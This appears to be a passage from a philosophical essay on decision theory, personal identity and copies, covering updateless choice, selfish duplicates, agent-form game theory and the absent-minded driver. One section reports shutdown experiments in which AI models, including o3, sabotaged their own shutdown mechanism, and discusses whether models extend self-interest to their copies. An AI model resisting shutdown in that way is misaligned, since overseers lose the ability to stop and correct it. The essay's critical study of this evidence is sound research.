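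Dana can refuse to pay without thinking that a different person would have seen heads. People who lose a raffle don't usually think someone else would have held their ticket if it had won. Dana can say "I would have been $2 richer if I were a payer and the coin had landed heads", mean herself by "I", and still keep her dollar because she knows the coin landed tails.

A strong version of the history view would deny that the Dana who sees tails is the same agent as the Dana who would have seen heads. If every observation is part of an agent's identity, they become different agents as soon as they see different sides of the coin. A weaker version could hold that their shared past before the toss makes them the same person in two possible futures. To test whether this matters for the choice, we can vary how much Dana cares about her heads-self separately from the odds she uses. The table shows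 what she gains by paying instead of refusing when the predictor is perfect.

| | Uses what she knows after tails | Uses the odds before the toss |
|---|---|---|
| Counts the heads-self's money equally with her own | −$1 | +$0.50 |
| Gives the heads-self's money no weight | −$1 | −$0.50 |

In the first column, she refuses however she regards her heads-self, because she is certain that nobody will receive the $2. In the second column, her decision depends on whether she cares about her heads-self, but that concern needn't depend on identity. Alice cares about two people who aren't her, and a person could be indifferent to what would have happened to herself. Identity affects the verdict only if we also assume that an agent should care about the heads-self exactly when they are the same person, and that she should set aside what she has learned about the coin.

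Hugo's case supports the same conclusion. Nearly everyone agrees that the man at the cash machine is the same man who was dying in the desert, but they still disagree about whether he should pay.

Neither verdict on the coin toss depends on a past that has left no trace. Dana can work out the value of paying from what she now remembers about the coin and the rules. A woman who woke up with exactly the same memories, even though no toss had taken place, would reach the same answer by the same reasoning.

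But an agent that chooses updatelessly may have to remember more. If Dana kept only her latest probabilities, as the boiler owner could, she would know that the coin landed tails but not that heads had been equally likely before the toss. Unless she had already worked out and stored a policy, she could no longer tell that the better policy included paying.

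## Should an agent that has been copied count the copy as itself?

Nobody ever received the $2 that Dana would have won on heads. A copy of an agent is different, because it really exists and can enjoy whatever the agent gives it. Suppose that while Mira sleeps, a machine makes an exact duplicate of her. One of the two women, Red, wakes in a red room and the other, Blue, in a blue room. Red then has a choice. She can have one unit of pleasure herself (option A), or Blue can have two (option B). Apart from the names and the rooms, the case is one that Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, gives in the discussion below his post *Where do selfish values come from?*

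Before she falls asleep, Mira is purely selfish, but she has no reason to favour one of the two women over the other. If she gives each a weight of ½, A is worth ½ × 1 = ½ to her and B is worth ½ × 2 = 1, so she wants Red to choose B. But when Red wakes up and learns which woman she is, A is worth 1 to her and B is worth nothing, so she chooses A if she is still selfish.

The conflict depends on how Mira divides her concern. If she gives Red a weight of *c* and Blue 1 − *c*, A is worth *c* and B is worth 2(1 − *c*), so she prefers B only if *c* is below 2/3. Suppose Red will wake in Mira's original body, and Mira cares mostly about that body, with *c* at 0.9. Then A is worth 0.9 and B is worth 0.2, so she prefers A, as Red does.

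In Dai's case, a selfish Red has nothing to gain from B, partly because Blue has no choice to make. If both women had the same choice and chose alike, each would get one unit from A or two from B. A selfish Red could then choose B if she took her own choice as evidence of Blue's.

Dana knew the coin had landed tails, so she would have kept her dollar no matter how much she cared about her heads-self. But for Red, B is better given everything she now knows, as long as she cares about Blue more than half as much as she cares about herself.

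### Three designs for a selfish agent

Dai's post asks how selfishness might work as a decision procedure, and describes three ways to build it:

1. The agent's perceptions determine its utility. Dai's example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner, which tries to get the best stream of inputs for itself.
2. The designer writes a detailed description of the agent into its goals. Its utility depends on what happens in the world to whoever fits the description, and these goals never change.
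3. The agent starts out caring about everyone. Each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

In the third design, an agent's history determines whom it cares about. By the time Mira falls asleep, her observations have ruled out everyone else alive. If Red and Blue both count as having made those observations, neither is ruled out, so Mira cares about both and wants Red to choose B. When Red sees a red wall, she stops caring about Blue, who sees a blue one, so she chooses A. If the rooms had looked the same and both women had been told the same things, they would still care about each other.

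The rule needs to specify what counts as having made an observation. Suppose Vera and Nell are both agents of this kind and have the same decision state by coincidence. They then have the same values, which favour only people who heard Tom ask for a lift in March. Vera heard him, but Nell only seems to remember it. If an apparent memory is enough, both women care about both of them until they observe different things on Friday. If only the real event counts, Nell cares about Vera and not about herself, and she keeps looking after herself only because she believes she is the woman who met Tom.

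On either reading, both women choose by their current values, so a defender of the state view can accept the third design. But on the second reading, those values refer to a past that Nell can't check, just as Vera's wish to keep her actual promises did.

Dai points out that agents of the first and third kinds are not reflectively consistent, which means that by their own standards they would want to change how they choose. Both refuse to pay when Dana's coin lands tails, although before the toss they would have wanted to be agents who pay. The copying case gives them a second reason to change. Before going to sleep, Mira can foresee that Red will choose A. If she could alter her motives so that Red would choose B, she would expect an outcome worth twice as much by her present values. An agent of the third kind would therefore turn itself into one of the second kind, with a permanent copy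 of its current values.

The argument is weaker for AIXI itself. Readers of the post point out that AIXI is uncomputable but considers only computable worlds, so it can't represent an exact copy of itself. The argument better fits a realistic agent that cares only about its own experiences and knows it will face a copying machine.

The second design avoids the conflict. If the built-in description fits both Red and Blue equally, Red will choose B, as Mira wanted. If it fits only Red, Mira wanted A all along. Dai doubts that human selfishness began this way, because people are not born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains. One reader replies that a pointer would do instead, just as an address in a computer's memory picks out data without describing it. But the same address on another computer leads to different data. Similarly, after a person is copied, Red's pointer would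 pick out Red and Blue's would pick out Blue, which brings the conflict back.

### Freezing values or rewinding them

An AI system of the third kind would freeze its values, because it judges every change by the values it has at the time. Dai thinks a human might instead decide that it was a mistake to let observations change whom she cares about, and try to restore her earlier values.

We can see how much depends on that point by giving Red a third option, C, in which a stranger with a quite different past gets three units of pleasure. The table adds up the pleasure of everyone she would care about at each stage.

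| Values that Red acts on | A: one unit for Red | B: two units for Blue | C: three units for the stranger | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen after she sees the red wall | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Rewound to just before the copying | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |
| Rewound to before her first observation | 1 | 2 | 3 | C |

Rewinding to the start removes all selfishness, because an agent of this kind began by caring about everyone and only its observations narrowed that concern. It also removes the effect of the agent's past on its values, so two agents of this design would want the same things after rewinding even if they had led completely different lives.

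After waking, Red places no value on B and C, so her values give her no reason to rewind. She would need another reason, and one might be that seeing a red wall doesn't justify caring less about a woman who sees a blue one. That is hard to deny, but if no observation justifies caring less about someone who observes something else, selfishness was a mistake from the beginning, and a selfish person will want a further argument for that.

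The result also depends on where the agent started. Dai chose universal concern as the starting point only to make the example concrete. Another reader suggests that infants first form the concept of a person, then learn concern for themselves and for others at different rates, depending on how strongly they feel other people's emotions. If human selfishness develops in roughly this way, it did not begin as universal concern, and reversing that development might leave a person with no concern for anybody.

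Dai mentions a third possibility, which is to keep the inconsistent way of choosing because one values having a decision theory that isn't too alien. He doesn't say which of the three is right.

### What a selfish copy will pay

How copies regard one another can change which bets they should accept, even when they agree on all the odds. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) considers a machine that tosses a fair coin and creates one woman if it lands heads and two if it lands tails. The women are identical and wake in identical rooms. Each can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails.

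Philosophers usually ask what probability each woman should assign to tails, and they disagree about whether it is 1/2 or 2/3. Armstrong leaves that dispute aside and works out what each woman should pay from the coin's odds, what she cares about, and the fact that identical women will make the same decision.

Let the price be *x*. If the women care about the total amount that everyone gains, a policy of buying is worth

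½ × (−*x*) + ½ × 2(1 − *x*) = 1 − 1.5*x*,

so they should pay up to £2/3. If they care about the average instead, the second woman's gain on tails no longer doubles the result, and buying is worth ½ × (−*x*) + ½ × (1 − *x*) = ½ − *x*. They should then pay no more than £1/2.

Selfishness is harder to define than altruism. Armstrong calls the two possible women Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, and assumes that if the coin lands heads, each is equally likely to be the one who exists. The table shows the value of buying from Sleeping Beauty's standpoint.

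| What Sleeping Beauty cares about | Heads, only she exists (chance 1/4) | Heads, only Snow White exists (1/4) | Tails, both exist (1/2) | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's total | −*x* | −*x* | 2 − 2*x* | £2/3 |
| Everyone's average | −*x* | −*x* | 1 − *x* | £1/2 |
| Herself, "physically" selfish | −*x* | 0 | 1 − *x* | £2/3 |
| Herself, "psychologically" selfish | −*x* | −*x* | 1 − *x* | £1/2 |

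When Sleeping Beauty and Snow White both exist and are selfish, neither cares about the other, whether their selfishness is physical or psychological. If only Snow White exists, a physically selfish Sleeping Beauty thinks of that as a world without her, while a psychologically selfish one cares about whoever has her mind there.

Armstrong bases the first attitude on the view that physical continuity makes someone the same person, which he associates with Olson, and the second on the view that psychological continuity does. But he then defines the two kinds of selfishness by the numbers in the table, so a price can be worked out without settling the dispute about identity. He thinks we should start with what an agent cares about and derive from it a concept of identity that is useful to that agent, rather than the reverse.

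*Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, a post on a discussion site, challenges an earlier version of the theory in which selfish people pay only £1/2. In its thought experiment, a gnome sits in each of two rooms before the coin toss and will adopt the goals of any human who appears there. There are four equally likely cases, since the gnome may be in either room and the coin may land either way. A human appears in the gnome's room in three of them, two of which are tails. The gnome should therefore advise paying up to £2/3, and a selfish person seems to have no reason to ignore this advice, since the gnome shares her goals exactly.

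However, the gnome cares only about its own room, and if that room stays empty, it doesn't care what happens in the other one. These are the values in the physically selfish row of the table. The post therefore makes a good case for one kind of selfishness, but someone who cares about whoever has her mind can reasonably reject the gnome's advice.

The difference becomes enormous with larger numbers. In a case Armstrong takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, physicists can't decide between two theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion trillion times as many copies of a certain philosopher as the other. If he wants the highest total winnings for all his copies, he should accept odds of a trillion trillion to one on the larger universe. If he is selfish, Armstrong says, he should bet only at even odds. Armstrong must mean psychologically selfish, because a physically selfish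 philosopher would take account of how much more likely he is to exist in the larger universe.

Two selfish copies can also have the same decision state but be rivals. Armstrong compares them to two nationalists who both believe "my country right or wrong" but live in different countries. If each copy wants everything for "me", they act alike when they face the same choice but disagree about which outcome is better. Armstrong thinks this limits what an agent can commit her successors to. One of his principles lets her bind herself to a future decision unless her later self has forgotten the commitment or has different preferences. Selfish copies do have different preferences, so this principle doesn't require Red to choose B. Like Dai, though, Armstrong thinks selfishness is unstable, because agents who could redefine it would want to.

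### Where a designer draws the line

Mira doesn't choose how much she cares about her copies, but a designer can choose how much an artificial agent cares about its own. In *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer (2019) calls this problem identity design and asks where one agent should end and another begin.

His main example is a fleet of self-driving cars. If all the cars of one make receive the same software updates, based partly on one another's data, it is awkward to say that each contains its own agent. But an owner may expect her car to put her safety first and to keep her location private. People may refuse to buy cars that don't favour their occupants, so if self-driving cars are safer than the alternatives, making them "selfish" could save more lives overall.

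The boundary between agents can also differ by purpose. Conitzer suggests that cars could share all their data but each protect its own occupants, or act for everyone's benefit but share little data. He adds that we may think of a system as several agents when two of its parts share no information, or when it erases a part's memory before assigning that part to a new user.

On the history view, erasing a machine's memory doesn't undo what it did for its last user. Conitzer doesn't need to deny this, because he asks which way of dividing a system would work well, and that depends on what the designer wants from it. A designer who wanted the most pleasure overall would build copies that choose B. This is a reason for the designer to build Red that way, but it gives an existing Red no reason to choose B unless she wants what the designer wanted.

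Current AI systems may already have an attitude toward their copies that nobody deliberately chose. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which is about legal liability for AI agents, argues that if an agent's goals refer to itself the way "my" does, its copies count as separate agents whose success wouldn't matter to the original. It cites experiments by Palisade Research on whether AI models would prevent their own shutdown. In the initial experiments, OpenAI's o3, now an older model, sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. When researchers told the models in the prompt that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again, those that already avoided shutdown did so more often.

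*How to Count AIs* takes this to suggest that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. The evidence is fairly weak, because the added sentences also drew attention to the shutdown and made it sound permanent. A model might also resist more strongly because no other copy could finish its task. A better test would offer a model a choice like Red's, in which it could accept a loss to give a copy a larger benefit, then repeat the offer with an unrelated system in the copy's place.

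### Concern by degrees

The weights of ½ that Mira gave Red and Blue could have been her chances of waking as each woman or how much she cared about each. The first reading seems to need a fact about which of the two she will be. Physicists and philosophers have argued about the second reading because of the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics. On this interpretation, a measurement splits the world into branches and every possible result occurs in one of them, so anyone who accepts it has to plan for many successors all the time.

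Greaves (2003) argues in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* that a person in this position shouldn't feel uncertain about what will happen to her, because once she knows which successors there will be, there is no further fact about which of them will be her. She has the same reasons to care about all of her futures that ordinary people have to care about their one future. She can therefore use the usual mathematics of decisions under risk, with degrees of concern in place of probabilities. For Mira the calculation is unchanged, and B is still worth twice as much as A.

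Greaves does not need to claim that a person is identical to any of her successors, but she needs a reason for the person to care about them in particular. Parfit's argument from division offers one, because the psychological continuity that gives people a reason to care about their futures can hold between Mira and both women. On that account, the two women's past matters because it connects them to Mira.

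*Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2008) argues that even this restriction is unnecessary. If weights of this kind work at all, they can apply to anything of value in a future branch, including the welfare of people who are not the agent's successors. The method then doesn't depend on questions about personal identity or survival. The paper also questions whether weights can capture everything an agent might care about, because she might have preferences about the branches as a whole. Mira might dislike one of her successors doing much better than the other. A leaves a gap of one unit between them and B leaves a gap of two, so she could prefer A without caring more about Red.

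The weights don't have to be equal, and the successors' histories could help to set them. *One world versus many* (2009) discusses a rule based on how much branching each successor remembers. Suppose someone splits into three people, and one of them later splits into two. Equal weighting would give each of the four successors 1/4. The rule would give 1/3 to each of the two who remember one split, and 1/6 to each of the two who remember two. The recorded past then counts directly in the choice, but the record is part of the successors' present state. Someone who thinks the actual splits should set the weights will disagree with the rule when a successor has false memories of them.

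Both women live whichever option Red takes, so her choice doesn't test whether she or Blue will survive. *Persons in Prospect* distinguishes a first-personal interest in surviving from first-personal concern for the self who survives, and only the second could affect what Red does. If she cares about Blue *k* times as much as about herself, she should choose B when *k* is above ½. She might choose B even if she is sure that Blue is someone else, as many people would for a sister. She might also believe that she and Blue are both Mira and still choose A, just as people who know they will be old fail to save for it.

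## Is one player a single agent or a new agent at each decision?

Red and Blue woke in different rooms, so it was natural to count them as two agents. Game theorists sometimes also assign one person's successive decisions to separate agents, even though they all occur in the same body.

### Two ways to count the players

Ines is on a quiz show. She can leave with £1, or stay and take one of two open boxes, one holding £2 and the other empty. In game theory, an *information set* is a set of points in a game that a player can't tell apart when she moves. Ines always knows where she is in the quiz, so each of her two decisions is its own information set. A strategy assigns an action to every information set, even one she will never reach, so she has four strategies.

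| First decision | Box she would take if she stayed | What Ines gets |
|---|---|---|
| Leave | £2 | £1 |
| Leave | Empty | £1 |
| Stay | £2 | £2 |
| Stay | Empty | £0 |

In the ordinary form of a game, one player chooses a whole strategy, so Ines picks the best row and gets £2. In the *agent form*, which the game theorist Reinhard Selten introduced in 1975, each information set has its own player. Ines becomes two agents, who both want what is best for her.

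Players are in a *Nash equilibrium* when none of them can do better by changing only her own action. "Leave, and take the empty box if I stayed" is an equilibrium in the agent form:

1. The agent who decides whether to leave gets £1 by leaving. If she stayed, the other agent would take the empty box and she would get nothing.
2. The agent who would choose a box never gets the chance, so changing her choice gains nothing.

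A single player could double her winnings by changing both actions together, so the strategy is stable among separate agents but is not the best plan for one player.

Someone might object that nobody would actually take the empty box. A stricter test, subgame perfection, rules out that choice because it requires agents to choose well even at points they never expect to reach. Selten's own test also rules it out, by allowing for agents who occasionally slip. If Ines stays by accident one time in a hundred, planning to take the full box is worth 0.99 × £1 + 0.01 × £2 = £1.01, while planning to take the empty one is worth £0.99. Under either test, only the strategy that earns £2 remains.

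The two forms agree in this way whenever the player has *perfect recall*, meaning she never forgets what she has known or done. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) explain in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* that suitably strict equilibria among the separate agents then lead to the same outcomes as the best strategies of a single player. Whether Ines is one agent or several therefore makes no practical difference, provided each agent would choose sensibly.

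### When a player forgets

The agreement can fail when an agent loses its memory. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes an agent who must press a red or a green button. Someone then erases its memory of the press, tells it this is the second time, and asks it to press again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing for pressing one of each, and it knows these rules throughout.

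Suppose that at each press the agent expects the other press to be red. Pressing red then earns $5 and pressing green earns nothing, so it presses red both times. Subgame perfection doesn't rule this out, because the agent reaches both decisions and chooses sensibly at each, given what it expects. Allowing for occasional slips doesn't rule it out either. If the other press is green one time in a hundred, pressing red still earns $4.95 on average, while pressing green earns 10 cents.

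Demski and his co-authors call an agent at a single decision an *agent-moment*, and a series of these grouped under one identity an *agent-over-time*. One agent-moment trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other, given the chance. Demski and his co-authors prove that an agent that picks its whole policy at once never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy, as long as a policy's value depends only on its outward behaviour.

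The theorem needs a further assumption for an agent that picks one action at a time, as in Dai's first updateless theory. Any policy that is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy must also look at least as good when the agent considers each action separately. The button problem violates this assumption, because pressing green twice is better overall but pressing green looks worse to an agent that expects to press red. The assumption is called "bold and unjustifiable" in the paper itself. Making it is close to assuming that the agent trusts itself, which the theorem was supposed to explain.

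A forgetful person can sometimes solve the problem by leaving herself an instruction. Ida learns in the morning which of two roads has flooded, but she will forget by the afternoon. Each road is equally likely to be the flooded one. She can cancel her trip in the morning, which is worth 2, or set out and choose a road in the afternoon.

| | Cancel | Set out, take the north road | Set out, take the south road |
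|---|---|---|---|
| South road flooded | 2 | 3 | −6 |
| North road flooded | 2 | −2 | 4 |

If Ida can't write anything down, her best plan is to cancel when the south road has flooded and otherwise set out, always taking the south road in the afternoon. This is worth (2 + 4)/2 = 3. But on a morning when she hears that the south road has flooded, she would prefer to set out and take the north road, which is worth 3 instead of 2. That works only if she can also change what she will do in the afternoon. A note that says "north" or "south" lets her do this, even if the note doesn't mention a flood, and raises the value of her plan to (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5.

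Piccione and Rubinstein use a problem with this structure to show that forgetting alone can make someone want to abandon the best plan. The economist Pierpaolo Battigalli objected that a player can't pass on a change of plan to a later stage at which she has no way of noticing it. In their reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein imagine an officer in the field who can't describe the enemy's position to the artillery but can tell it whether to fire. Someone can therefore pass on an order without being able to pass on the reasons for it. In Ida's case, the word on the note is part of her decision state in the afternoon, and it guides her choice as well as remembering the morning would have.

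### Stages that distrust one another

A March 2026 post on a discussion site is about how an agent's stages can fail to cooperate even when they all want the same thing. One of its characters, Dean, wants to be hard-working. He would get more done if he went to bed early, but he expects to waste the next day however well he sleeps, so he stays up working every night.

The post models this as a game between the stages of one agent. Each day the agent chooses from the same list of actions. Every action has a value, and values count for less the later they arrive. Each stage responds to what earlier stages have done and has beliefs about how later ones will respond. The agent is *locally rational* if no stage, given its beliefs, could raise the total of these discounted values by changing only its own action. This is an equilibrium in the agent form, which treats each day's stage as a separate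 player.

The post's example is an agent who keeps to a strict, inferior routine because she believes her later stages would punish any lapse forever. In a numerical version, she chooses each day among three actions worth 0, 1 and 2, and each day counts for nine-tenths as much as the day before. Her policy is to choose 1 as long as she has always chosen 1, and 0 forever after any other choice.

- If she chooses 1 today, the total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.
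- If she chooses 2 today, she gets 2 and then nothing.

So she chooses 1 every day, and her beliefs about her later stages are correct. Choosing 2 every day would have been worth 20.

The post acknowledges a weakness in the threat. Suppose one stage chooses 2 anyway. The next stage is supposed to punish this by choosing 0, but if all the later stages will choose 0 regardless, it is better off choosing 2. Only an agent willing to hurt herself for no gain would carry out the punishment.

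Self-punishment can't survive in this game if every stage would choose sensibly after every possible history. Let *g* be the smallest number that the shortfall from 20 never exceeds, whatever has happened so far. Any stage can choose 2 today and leave a shortfall of at most *g* tomorrow, which counts as 0.9*g* today. If every stage chooses at least that well, the shortfall never exceeds 0.9*g*. Since *g* is the smallest such number, it must be zero. For agents like this one, with a shared goal and a full memory, lasting distrust depends on threats that it would be foolish to carry out. The agent with the two buttons can distrust itself without such threats, because it has forgotten its own press. People whose preferences change over time may also have good reason to distrust their later selves.

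The post conjectures that a shared identity, meaning the agent's model of itself, can take the place of mutual trust. A recovering alcoholic usually refuses a drink because she sees herself as someone who doesn't drink and expects to see herself that way next week, not because she has calculated how drinking would affect her predictions about next week. The proposed theorem is that, for some kinds of locally rational agent, there is an identity that all the stages respect, so they no longer need to reason about one another's beliefs.

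The conjecture remains unproved. According to the post, which gives only the rough shape of a theorem, the model still needs a better account of what the stages believe about one another and a better notion of equilibrium. Even if the conjecture is true, a shared identity might not lead to good choices. The post suggests that the agent with the strict routine also has an identity, as someone paranoid about her later stages. Another character, Charlie, is so attached to being a hard worker that she feels too guilty to rest, and she gets less done as a result.

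A self-model is present in the agent now, even if the memories behind it are false, so a defender of the state view can accept the role the conjecture gives the self-model.

### The absent-minded driver

In the problems so far, a player never faced the same information set twice. Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example allows this. A man in a bar is planning his drive home along a motorway. The first exit leads to a dangerous area (worth 0 to him), the second leads home (worth 4), and if he passes both, he spends the night at a motel (worth 1). The exits look the same, and when he reaches one, he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

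His two junctions therefore form a single information set, and any policy must treat them alike. If he always exits, he gets 0, and if he always continues, he gets 1. He can do better by choosing at random at each junction. If he continues with probability *p*, the trip is worth

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

This is highest when 4 − 6*p* = 0, so he should continue with probability 2/3, which makes the trip worth 4/3 on average. Random choice helps only because he can face the same information set twice on one trip. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that in problems where this never happens, some strategy without randomness does at least as well as any random one.

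The table shows what happens on average if he makes 900 trips with this plan.

| What he does | Trips | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Exits at the first junction | 300 | 0 |
| Continues once, then exits | 200 | 800 |
| Continues twice | 400 | 400 |
| All trips | 900 | 1,200 |

When he reaches a junction, he may wonder which one it is. A belief about this is *self-locating* because it concerns where he is in the world rather than what the world is like. Over the 900 trips, he reaches the first junction 900 times and the second 600 times, so 900 of his 1,500 visits are to the first. It seems reasonable for him to believe with probability 3/5 that he is at the first junction.

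### What does he control at a junction?

Suppose the driver thinks that whatever probability he now chooses will apply at this junction and at any later one. Call the new probability of continuing *q*. If he is at the first junction, the rest of the trip is worth 4*q* − 3*q*². If he is at the second, it is worth *q* + 4(1 − *q*) = 4 − 3*q*. His expected payoff is therefore

3/5 × (4*q* − 3*q*²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3*q*) = 8/5 + 6*q*/5 − 9*q*²/5.

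This is highest at *q* = 1/3, where it equals 1.8. Keeping to the original 2/3 gives 1.6, so he seems to have a reason to change his plan. But if he switches to 1/3 at every junction, the whole trip is worth 4/3 − 3/9 = 1, which is less than he would have got by following the plan he made in the bar.

Now suppose he thinks he is choosing only for the junction in front of him, and that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other junction, as planned.

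- If he exits, he expects 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5.
- If he continues, he expects 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 6/5 + 2/5 = 8/5.

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein give both calculations, and say that discussions with Robert Aumann and Roger Myerson helped them develop the second approach. They also prove that in any problem of this kind, the best plan can't be improved by changing a single decision and leaving the others fixed.

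Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, conclude that the example contains no paradox or inconsistency. On their account, the driver can decide only what to do at the junction where he is, but he knows that he will reason the same way at the other junction. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that it isn't obvious why a change of mind should not affect what he does when he faces identical circumstances again.

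Both sides have a point. The driver acts at only one junction at a time, but if a good argument persuades him to change his plan now, it should also persuade him at the other junction. The calculation that gives 1/3 applies this reasoning only to junctions still ahead. If he is at the second junction, he has already passed the first, and the figure of 3/5 is calculated on the assumption that he did so using the old probability of 2/3. A driver who thinks he chooses the same way every time can't also assume that he used 2/3 at the first junction and is now using 1/3.

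One fix is to find a probability of continuing that he would not want to change after using it to work out his beliefs. If he continues with probability *q*, his probability of being at the first junction is 1/(1 + *q*). The same calculation then gives a best response of (4 − 3*q*)/6, which equals *q* when *q* = 4/9. He no longer wants to change this plan, but it makes the trip worth 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than under his original plan.

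### Counting trips or visits

Reaching a junction also seems to make the trip more valuable to the driver. In the bar he values his plan at 4/3, but at a junction he values the same plan at 1.6, although he always knew he would reach one. Piccione and Rubinstein report that Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern noted this. The driver would accept slightly more than 4/3 to give up the trip while in the bar, then refuse the same offer at a junction.

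The increase comes from counting visits instead of trips. A trip that reaches the second junction counts twice in the average of 1.6, and those trips tend to go better. *The Forgetful Passenger*, another paper by Aumann, Hart and Perry, shows that a change of this kind can be reasonable. A forgetful passenger is riding with a driver who continues with probability 1/2 at each junction. A lottery ticket costs $30 and pays $100 if the car passes both exits. At the start, a ticket has a one-in-four chance of winning and loses $5 on average. But if the passenger buys one at every junction, he gains $5 a trip on average:

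½ × (−$30) + ¼ × (−$60) + ¼ × ($200 − $60) = $5.

A ticket is a bad buy at the first junction and a good one at the second, but it is worth buying on balance. A player can still consistently refuse a ticket at the start, because buying at every junction is a different deal from buying once.

The driver could instead count each trip once and divide it equally among the junctions he reaches on it. If he plans to continue with probability 2/3, a third of his trips include only the first junction and two-thirds include both. His probability of being at the first is then 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3. The dispute that Armstrong left aside is similar. It usually concerns the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a woman wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if tails, with no memory of the earlier waking. "Thirders" count wakings and give heads a probability of 1/3, while "halfers" count runs of the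 experiment and give it 1/2.

Piccione and Rubinstein point out that a halfer can lose money. Suppose that each time the woman wakes, someone offers her a bet that wins $1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses $1 if it landed tails. If she gives heads a probability of 1/2, the bet looks good, so she accepts it every time. But if the coin lands tails, she wakes twice and loses $2, so her average result is ½ × $1.10 − ½ × $2 = −$0.45. She can avoid this by remembering that if she accepts now, she'll accept at any other waking too. She then calculates the correct average and refuses.

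So whether someone should count trips or visits depends on how much she thinks her choice determines. The table applies both ways of counting to the driver. In the last column, he assumes he chooses the same way at every junction, including any he has already passed, and revises his beliefs about his location accordingly.

| | He chooses for this junction only and keeps to 2/3 at the other | He chooses for every junction at once |
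|---|---|---|
| Counts visits | Exiting and continuing are both worth 1.6, so he can keep to 2/3 | Continues with probability of about 0.53 |
| Counts trips | Exiting is worth 1.33 and continuing 1.67, so he departs from 2/3 | Continues with probability 2/3 |

The figure 0.53 comes from a reader of *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Wei Dai's post named after Aumann, Hart and Perry's paper. The reader notes that maximising the average per visit counts a trip through both junctions twice, even though the driver receives the payoff only once. Counting trips and choosing for every junction at once removes this error, because the plan then has the same value at a junction as in the bar. Counting visits and choosing for one junction at a time also avoids it, because the effect of changing each choice then counts once, in proportion to how often the driver makes that choice.

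In each of these successful combinations, the driver's view of what he controls fits his way of counting. He cannot work out what he should do from the probability of being at the first junction unless he also specifies what his choice determines. Cooper and colleagues' result about causal decision theory extends the top-left combination in the table, which pairs causal choice with a thirder's way of counting.

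### Is following the plan enough?

Dai asks why the driver needs any of this, since he could remember or recompute the plan that was best in the bar and follow it. Updateless choice gives the same answer. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* notes that the driver's choices at the two intersections match only because of his imperfect memory, without the predictor that usually appears in such problems.

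Testing a plan by changing one decision at a time doesn't always find the best plan. If we alter the button problem so that the agent can't tell its two presses apart, pressing red both times still passes this test, because changing one press loses $5. Demski and colleagues point out that Dai's first updateless theory would now recommend green every time. Under that theory, choosing an action for one press also chooses it for the other, so the agent compares $10 for green with $5 for red.

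The test also fails for a driver who can't randomise. If he plans always to continue, he is equally likely to be at either junction, and exiting is worth 2, so he wants to exit. But if he plans always to exit, he must be at the first junction, and continuing is worth 4 because he would exit at the second. Neither plan is stable, yet always continuing is better than always exiting. Piccione and Rubinstein think the paradox is strongest in this version, and they object to assuming that a rational person always has a random device available.

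In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board constructs a variant of the problem in which even the best plan is not optimal when each decision is considered separately. His variants drop the assumption that a player's information sorts the points of a game into separate groups. For example, a driver might know where he was at the first junction but be unsure at the second whether he had reached it. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) note that a game with several forgetful players may have no Nash equilibrium if the players randomise at each decision, as the driver does.

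Following the plan is therefore the more reliable method. It also requires less of the driver than updateless choice required of Dana, who had to judge her policy as if she hadn't seen tails. The driver knew in the bar that he would reach a junction, and reaching one rules out none of the three ways his trip could end. So he can follow his plan and still think that Dana should refuse to pay.

### Two junctions, one decision state

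The agent form assigns one agent to each information set. The driver has only one information set, so he would be a single agent who may act twice, not a separate agent at each junction. To get the result that Aumann, Hart and Perry defend, we have to divide him further, with a new agent each time he reaches a junction. The number of agents thus depends on whether we count his information sets or the times he chooses.

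In Itzhak Gilboa's version, which Piccione and Rubinstein describe, the driver is two independent agents, each equally likely to be the one at the first junction. The game has an equilibrium in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. If the one who exits goes first, they get 0, and if the other goes first, they get 4, so the average is 2. The single driver can't achieve this average, because he would have to follow different instructions depending on which of the two agents he is, and nothing in his decision state tells him that.

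His histories do differ, because he has passed an exit by the time he reaches the second junction. He would do best to continue at the first junction and exit at the second, which gets him 4. If he could drop a coin into a cup at the first junction and look for it later, he would get home every time, and his trip would be worth 4 instead of 4/3. Without a trace like this, he can't use the difference between his histories. In the notation used for Vera and Nell, *s*(*h*) is the same at both junctions, so π(*s*(*h*)) is too.

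Vera and Nell were different women with the same decision state. The driver at the second junction is the same man who passed the first, yet people still disagree about whether to treat him as one player or two. A supporter of the history view can say that the driver, having passed one exit, ought to take the next, but the driver can't act on that advice without knowing where he is. He needs to know how many choices his present state may govern and how to count them, and his identity over time doesn't settle either question.

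The driver can act differently at the two junctions even though his decision state is the same at both, because he chooses at random each time. On 2/9 of his trips, he continues at the first junction and exits at the second, which gets him home.

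## Do two agents share a decision because of a common past or a common procedure?

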